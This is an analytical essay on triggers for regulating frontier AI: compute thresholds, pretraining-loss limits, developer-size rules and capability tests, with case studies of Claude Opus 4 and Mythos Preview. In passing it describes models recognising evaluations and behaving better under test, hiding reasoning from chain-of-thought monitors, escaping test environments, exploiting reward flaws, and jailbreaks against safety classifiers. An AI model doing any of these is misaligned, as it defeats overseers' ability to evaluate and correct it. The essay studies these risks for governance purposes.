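On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay mostly about whether labs should limit pretraining loss. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan also disclosed in the essay that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10^26 operations, and often "considerably less". His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

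Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The rule then gives about 7 × 10^25 operations. If even one Anthropic model is above 10^26, SB 53 covers the company, but the company doesn't have to publish reports for capable models below that threshold.

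In early 2025, Anthropic said that its Sonnet 3.7 model had used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most of its new releases were still below that threshold.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its own pace could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. A law that used this threshold could then fail to cover the most capable models.

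According to the technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. That would be the clearest failure of a compute threshold so far, but he also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so whoever trained the model involved would need to confirm the claim.

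Anthropic has a stake in this, since it has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. But it expects the lower threshold to constrain it more than most of its rivals, and those rivals can learn from the disclosure how efficiently it trains. The figures are good evidence that 10^26 no longer identifies the strongest models at one leading company. They don't show whether 10^25 still does, because nobody has said how much less "considerably less" is.

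### How models improve without crossing the line

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimated that improvements for language models were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in mid-2024 would need only 10^25 by the end of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. Models below a fixed compute threshold therefore get stronger every year, even if no developer is trying to avoid it.

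Reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Suppose Brackley spends 1% more compute on B4 and gains as much as it would have from ten times the compute. The official count rises from 2.40 × 10^25 to 2.42 × 10^25, but B4 now performs like a model trained with 2.4 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning at the leading labs now takes far more than 1%. Counting it helps somewhat, but Anthropic's totals already include it and most are still under the line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

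Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July 2026, senior US officials accused the makers of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, of copying American models this way. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh argues that data drives most AI progress and that competitors can easily extract it through a public service, which would explain why developers who fall behind catch up within months.

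When a developer distils another developer's stronger model, the new model's compute count leaves out the operations used to train the stronger one. The stronger model had to be trained first, so if it was above the compute threshold, regulators could have learned about its dangerous abilities before the copies appeared. But they would still have no control over the developers of the copies, who may have weaker safeguards or publish their weights.

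Users can also get better results after training by letting a model reason for longer or try again. Suppose B4 breaks into a certain network on one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who pays for 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9^20), even though B4's training compute hasn't changed. Brackley can limit how much computing its customers buy, but anyone who has a copy of the weights is limited only by their own budget.

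### Is the filter still worth having?

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds mainly by describing the alternative. Without some filter, a government would have to require expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that obviously lack them. Many start-ups could not afford the tests, though large companies could. The article therefore proposes, as Heim and Koessler do, testing only models above a compute threshold.

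It also argues that developers are unlikely to cheat, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is probably still true, but a developer that can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations has no need to lie. The article also assumes that the most capable language models are consistently those trained with the most compute, an assumption that looks much weaker after Anthropic's disclosure.

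One fix the article suggests, which it calls "a bit of a fudge", is to also cover any model as capable as those above the compute threshold. This closes the gap in principle, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it, and the reason for using compute was to avoid such testing.

A simpler fix is to lower the compute threshold, as Anthropic wants. If better algorithms keep doubling the value of compute every nine months, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 30 months of progress. If AI speeds up its own research until compute doubles in value every three months, the same change offsets only ten months.

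A lower threshold also reaches smaller companies. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill that set the threshold at 10^25 operations and that he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough cost estimate partly supports his warning. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and training uses 40% of its capacity of 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10^26 costs ten times as much. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford either.

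Heim and Koessler anticipated two pressures on the compute threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more small firms can then reach it. The first pressure is now clearly stronger at the frontier, but a government that lowers the threshold will regulate more start-ups unless it adds a second condition.

Compute still limits what developers can do. If a model like Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov supposes, and new methods have made training three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 operations. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The company's accounts include much of this compute that the count for a single training run leaves out.

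### The size of the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed that governments regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. One possible trigger is a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

Developers control their spending and know it early, as they do with training compute. Brackley's board approves the budget before the year begins, and auditors check it afterwards. The total also includes the salaries of people who invent better algorithms and the cost of failed experiments, so training more efficiently doesn't take a company outside the rules.

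Revenue is easier to look up but less suitable as a trigger, because it depends on customers and may come years after a company has built something dangerous. American lawmakers have nevertheless favoured it. A federal draft from June 2026 would have put its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected the draft to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

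It matters a great deal whether a law joins size and compute with "and" or with "or". The table applies three possible rules to Brackley and three other invented developers.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Run above 10^25 | Run above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackley | 2.4 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $8 billion | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
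| Rich laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $4 billion | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up with one mid-sized model | 1.5 × 10^25 | $30 million | $60 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small firm that distils a leading model | 5 × 10^24 | $10 million | $20 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A law that covers only companies with both high revenue and high compute exempts the start-up, but it also exempts Brackley, which is efficient enough to stay under the compute threshold, and the rich laboratory, which has nothing to sell. The spending rule covers both and still exempts the start-up. It looks like the best of the three for choosing which companies to supervise.

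A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, goes partly in this direction. Introduced in July 2026, it would set duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September and that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

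A spending threshold may count money spent on self-driving cars or advertising systems that have little to do with the risks in question. A group of companies could also stay under the threshold by splitting the spending between affiliates, unless the law requires their spending to be combined. Brackley's budget crosses $1 billion once and stays above it while the company trains one model after another, so a regulator would need another measure, such as compute, to decide when to evaluate each model.

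None of the three rules applies to the firm in the last row. If it copies B4's hacking ability and publishes the weights, it could do as much damage as Brackley. Exempting small firms saves them real costs, but they are also the developers that liability deters least.

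## Pretraining loss as the trigger

Compute thresholds miss developers who get more capability from each operation. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has less of this problem because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Within weeks, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that a limit on loss would have stopped a weaker model and allowed a stronger one.

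### Measuring and forecasting loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score its predictions using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the words "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

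L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens the model predicts. Suppose B4 is given "I" and predicts the rest of "I really like chocolate", giving "really" a probability of 20%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.54. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 20%, the loss falls to 1.30. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

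The loss L is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, here about 4.6, so B4's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 4.6 equally likely tokens. Developers measure loss on text held out of the training data so that the model can't do well by memorising it.

Loss is unusually easy to forecast. As compute grows, it falls along a smooth curve, unlike scores on many particular tasks. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows a curve that OpenAI used to decide how to train GPT-4. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* gives a formula for another such curve:

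L = 1.69 + 514.5/10^(0.156c) + 560.2/10^(0.1512c)

In this formula, c is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.97 for a model trained with 1% of B4's compute and 1.89 for one trained with 10%. If Brackley trained both of these smaller models and their losses matched these values, it could expect a loss of about 1.83 for B4.

Long-range forecasts are riskier. The same post compares this formula with an earlier one, L = 26.387/10^(0.05c), from research that Kaplan led in 2020. The two formulas almost agree at 10^21 operations, giving losses of 2.34 and 2.35. At B4's compute they give 1.83 and 1.42, largely because the earlier formula has no floor, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as compute grows. Brackley should therefore forecast from models that aren't much smaller than B4.

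Brackley can also check the loss at any point in a training run and stop just before it reaches a limit. It would be much harder to stop a run just before B4 learned to break into a fifth network.

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw them out. If this is right, the loss after pretraining measures the abilities that all the later work depends on.

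The post gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from the company's codebase. Code is more predictable than most writing, so these losses are much lower than those for B4 above, and the two sets aren't comparable. The table converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
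|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that nobody has identified |

The differences in loss look small beside the changes in what the models could do, but experiments by Du (2024) make the link easier to believe. When the training text, tokenisation and model design stayed the same, models of different sizes with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. Loss may therefore summarise ability better than size or compute does. But companies differ in all three of the things held constant, so the result doesn't show that models from different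 companies with equal loss are equally capable.

Pachocki expects models in the next range to be more capable and harder to check. They will probably be better at recognising tests, and current alignment audits will probably work less well on them. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the arguments that they are safe, before anyone first uses the models.

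He also proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set another limit.

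Pachocki wants to act soon because AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model with a loss of 0.76 suddenly began solving them. He thinks a similarly sudden series of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Loss is already falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a company under five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research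 and investment in computing, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of this graph. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort a comparison of those two models but probably doesn't explain a change in 2026, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the test code, which could make it easier for their successors to predict. One outside result counts somewhat against this. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's.

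### Comparing companies, and the unknown floor

Pachocki concedes that pretraining loss has four weaknesses as a measure: companies use different test sets and training data, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Comparing two companies' losses could be misleading even if both used the same test set. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so the average loss per token is lower.

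Suppose OpenAI's method splits a piece of code into 100 tokens and a rival's splits it into 130. Both models predict the code equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 91 for each. OpenAI's model has a loss of 0.91 per token, the same as GPT-4. The rival's has a loss of 0.70, which would put it in the range where Pachocki expects unknown new abilities, even though it predicts the code no better.

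Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested a fix in a statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, announcing the MAI-2 result. Companies could report bits per byte, which divides the total by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. If the code in the example takes up 400 bytes, both models score 0.33.

Companies would still have to agree on which text to test models on. They would need a common set that none of them had trained on, presumably held by an outside body that ran the tests. Microsoft could use OpenAI's private test set only because OpenAI let it. Pachocki notes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Similarly, a limit measured on code would allow a company to train a stronger chemistry model if it used very little code in training.

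Successive limits on loss are hard to place because the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach, is unknown. The floor is above zero because even a perfect model couldn't predict some code, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss on OpenAI's code shrinks with compute as fast as it does in the formula with the 1.69 floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would then take about 2.5 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, which could be a routine upgrade, but about 22 times as much if the floor is 0.6. Equally spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger leaps in ability as models approached the floor.

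### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that reinforcement learning can then make the model much stronger while barely changing its loss.

To show this, he combined OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家 report the results.

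| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum.

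The figures are persuasive about what these models could do when OpenAI finished them, but they are weaker evidence against Pachocki's idea that loss measures potential. OpenAI had not trained either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 22 points above GPT-4o. If similar training had added 22 points to GPT-4.5, it would have scored 159, well above o3. Nobody knows whether the gains would have added up this way, but a regulator might reasonably worry about a model that is one round of training away from being the strongest in the world, especially if someone could steal its weights and do that training themselves.

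Even so, a regulator couldn't have used a limit on pretraining loss to cap ability at a certain level. At a loss of about 0.90, the best score rose from 127 with GPT-4o to 149 with o3 about a year later. A fixed loss limit gets weaker as reinforcement learning improves, much as a fixed compute threshold does as algorithms improve.

The limit could also have had little effect for years. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. A company using loss as its only trigger would have seen almost no reason for concern while models learned to reason at length. OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have much more effect now. It could lose that effect if companies went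 back to improving their models mainly in other ways.

### When a developer wants a worse score

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. For example, teachers whose pay depends on exam results may teach only what is in the exam, which makes the results a worse measure of what pupils know. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that the same would happen to pretraining loss.

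Pachocki's partial answer is that many research teams have worked hard to lower perplexity, and doing so has kept producing better models. But those teams all wanted a low loss, whereas a company close to a limit would want a high one, and it is far easier to make a model look worse at predicting text than to make it look better.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of e^−100, they would add 0.1 to its average loss and could raise it from 0.70 to 0.80. The company could teach the model to use the letter again after the test.

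An auditor who checked the loss token by token would catch this trick. It would be harder to object if a company trained on less code, or moved some of its ordinary training to a later stage and declared pretraining finished. Pachocki himself says that new methods can blur the line between stages. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it gives people a definite number to argue about.

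A company can also make things worse while responding honestly to the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and Brackley expects its next model, B5, to reach 0.68. It could stop pretraining at 0.70 and use the computing it saved for reinforcement learning. B5 might end up as capable as Brackley had planned, but with more of its behaviour shaped by a scoring system. If that system has flaws, the model can learn to exploit them instead of doing the task. Kaplan worries that limits on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more, and perhaps less safe, training afterwards.

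The evidence on this is suggestive at best. According to IT之家's report on Anthropic's system cards, models with larger pretrained bases scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated tests: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But these are only four models, and they probably differ in more than size. Kaplan also cautions that models have become more aware of being evaluated, so lower scores may partly reflect models behaving better when they recognise a test.

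Kaplan concedes Pachocki's point that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan thinks developers can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they also strengthen the separate models that do the monitoring. If he is wrong, the case for limiting pretraining becomes much stronger, because reinforcement learning on a weaker base model would at least leave more of the reasoning visible.

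### Loss as one measurement among several

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to check measurements of models that aren't available to outsiders, and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor.

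The two chief scientists disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and never proposed that a company could ignore everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan says that a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss, and he published Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the curve's shape with OpenAI's, but not its height.

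Independent reactions to Pachocki's post mostly favoured tracking loss. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity a natural metric to base limits on. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, was unsure it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz called it a good candidate for one measure among several, and estimated that it missed at least half the picture. Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version in which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought this would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and that perplexity limits could be part of the best system.

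These reactions seem about right. Developers control loss more precisely than most other factors, but it is even less directly connected to harm than a capability score is. Mowshowitz questions even the link between loss and mathematical ability, since both could have improved over the same months without one causing the other.

The best reason to use loss anyway is that capability tests only cover abilities that somebody has thought of. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and that developers may not be testing for the ones that come next. A record low loss is an early, easily measured sign that a model may be able to do something new, which is a good reason to test it more widely before anyone relies on it. Loss is a weak basis for halting development, however, because Kaplan's figures show that a fixed limit could halt the weaker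 of two models rather than the stronger.

A hard limit would also need a much clearer condition for lifting it than Pachocki has given. In Karnofsky's if-then commitments, the safeguard addresses a particular danger, so a developer can check whether determined users can still get help with a weapon. A limit at 0.70 guards against abilities that nobody can name yet, and "a successor to CoT monitors" could mean almost anything. Unless companies agree beforehand on what the new monitors have to catch, and how reliably, each will be tempted to decide that its own are good enough.

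## Measured capabilities as the trigger

A capability threshold starts from a dangerous ability that someone has already identified, unlike a limit on pretraining loss. Most AI companies with published safety policies use such thresholds, and test results have changed how at least two important models reached the public. The second was Claude Mythos Preview, where the company's written policy didn't require the change.

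### Choosing the capability

Companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggested five criteria for a good tripwire.

1. There is a plausible story in which a widely released, unprotected model with this ability would add to the dangers society already faces.
2. Keeping the risk low could require difficult protections. If the protections are easy, nobody needs to promise them in advance.
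3. Without them, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of a final, decisive test.
5. Models might have the ability fairly soon.

B4's ability to break into defended networks unaided plausibly meets all five. An ability to write phishing emails probably fails the first, because criminals already write them well enough. It probably also fails the third.

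Karnofsky listed six AI capabilities as candidate triggers. An AI could coach a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon, or help a modestly funded state programme make far worse ones. It could strengthen the cyber operations of a similarly funded state programme, or greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective and automating AI research.

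### Wording the threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for withholding a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The table shows how four companies word a threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from its February 2026 policy, which replaced the version METR quoted.

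| Company | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Tools available in 2023, in its tests of Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training | Give meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
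| Google (first level) | Groups with low to medium resources | Add to the expected harm, at a severe scale, in set scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft ("High", one of two routes) | People with medium skill, such as a science education | Meaningfully improve their ability to develop and deliver a known weapon | Tools available now, including open-weight models |

Nobody can measure "significantly" or "meaningful" without deciding how much help counts. Anthropic had this problem with a higher threshold, for models that significantly help expert teams create novel weapons. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading this model and many others had already crossed the threshold by making such teams more productive. The company took the threshold to mean something more like continuous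 access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. That interpretation is sensible, but Anthropic published it alongside the results of the model it was judging, when it had the most to gain from a lenient reading.

xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more on numerical benchmarks, according to METR. A number leaves less room for argument, though it is only useful if the benchmark tracks the danger.

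The baseline in the last column can determine whether a developer ever has to act. Suppose a novice using 2023 tools has a 1% chance of making a weapon, each new model adds two percentage points, and a developer must act when a model adds at least five points. A developer that compares each model with the one before never has to act, however high the chance gets. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Comparing every model with the 2023 tools avoids the problem, because the third model would cross the threshold, but a fixed baseline can hold a developer to a standard that its rivals ignore.

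### Cheap tests and a hard one

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that a developer could in principle run and base a decision on. To test for weapons ability, the model might coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Brackley might give B4 to someone with no training and ask them to break into a real company's network, with the company's consent and its security staff on duty.

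Such a test could take months, so Brackley attacks ten simulated networks instead. This quicker test is well designed if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the harder test too, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model would pass the harder test.

Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos Preview show how the two kinds can disagree. The table gives the results for help with known weapons.

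| Test | Result Anthropic considers notable | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks done by the model alone | Above 0.80 | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Biologists writing a laboratory protocol with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

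The first two tests are automated. In the third, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for producing a virus that is hard to make and whose recipe scientists had already published. The 12 people using Mythos Preview did better than the 10 using Opus 4.6 and the six with only the internet, but even their best protocol had two critical failures, either of which would have ruined the whole procedure. With a perfect protocol, they would still have had to do laboratory work that experts find hard.

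More than a dozen experts also tried to plan attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treats that level as a meaningful signal for known weapons. For novel weapons, the signal was a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no expert gave a 4.

Mythos Preview passed the easy tests and failed the hard one, and its expert ratings were borderline. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but still applied the safeguards. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

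### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may only reflect poor prompting or tools, so testers have to work to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Anthropic used versions of Mythos Preview that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, gave them search and specialist tools, let them reason at length, and rewrote prompts after studying failures. For the automated biology tests, it reported the highest score from several versions of the model. Attackers may work just as hard to draw out a model's abilities, but only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include a commitment on elicitation.

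Luck also affects the result. Suppose B4 has a 50% chance of breaking into each of Brackley's ten networks, independently of the others. It will stay under the threshold of five networks in 38% of tests. Lowering the threshold to three reduces that to 5%, but causes more false alarms. A model with a 20% chance on each network would reach a threshold of three in 32% of tests, compared with 3% for a threshold of five.

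A safety buffer protects against bad luck and weak elicitation as well as later improvement, but nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer and the amount of computing testers should use for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer.

Google used a buffer with Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model passed Google's early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google thought a revision could reach the critical level within months, so it sped up work on protections.

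### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The system card, as quoted by Newman and colleagues, described "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

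The finding changed the terms of the release but didn't prevent it. Anthropic has kept the safeguards since. Its February 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve them whatever competitors do, and the company judged the safeguards on Mythos Preview to be at least as strong. By June 2026 it had gone further by having its new model, Fable 5, pass most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

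Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory to try to settle the original question. The results were ambiguous and didn't show that the risk was high, although the company's quick tests could no longer show that it was low. Anthropic says such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

This case is good evidence that a capability threshold can lead a company to prepare. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that it could afford the safeguards. The case is weaker evidence about what a company would do if the required safeguards didn't exist yet or would cost it a year of sales.

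### Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually strong, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely from February 24, 2026. The model then found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It found nearly all of them, and worked out how to exploit many, without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

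Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

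On April 7, Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws first. The company said it would not offer models this strong to everyone until it had better safeguards.

That took nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with classifiers that route cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with those safeguards removed. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, participants in an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards), but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

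Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing the safeguards. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that access was back by July 1. The model's abilities were the same in both weeks, so if Anthropic understood the order correctly, the change was in the government's confidence in the safeguards.

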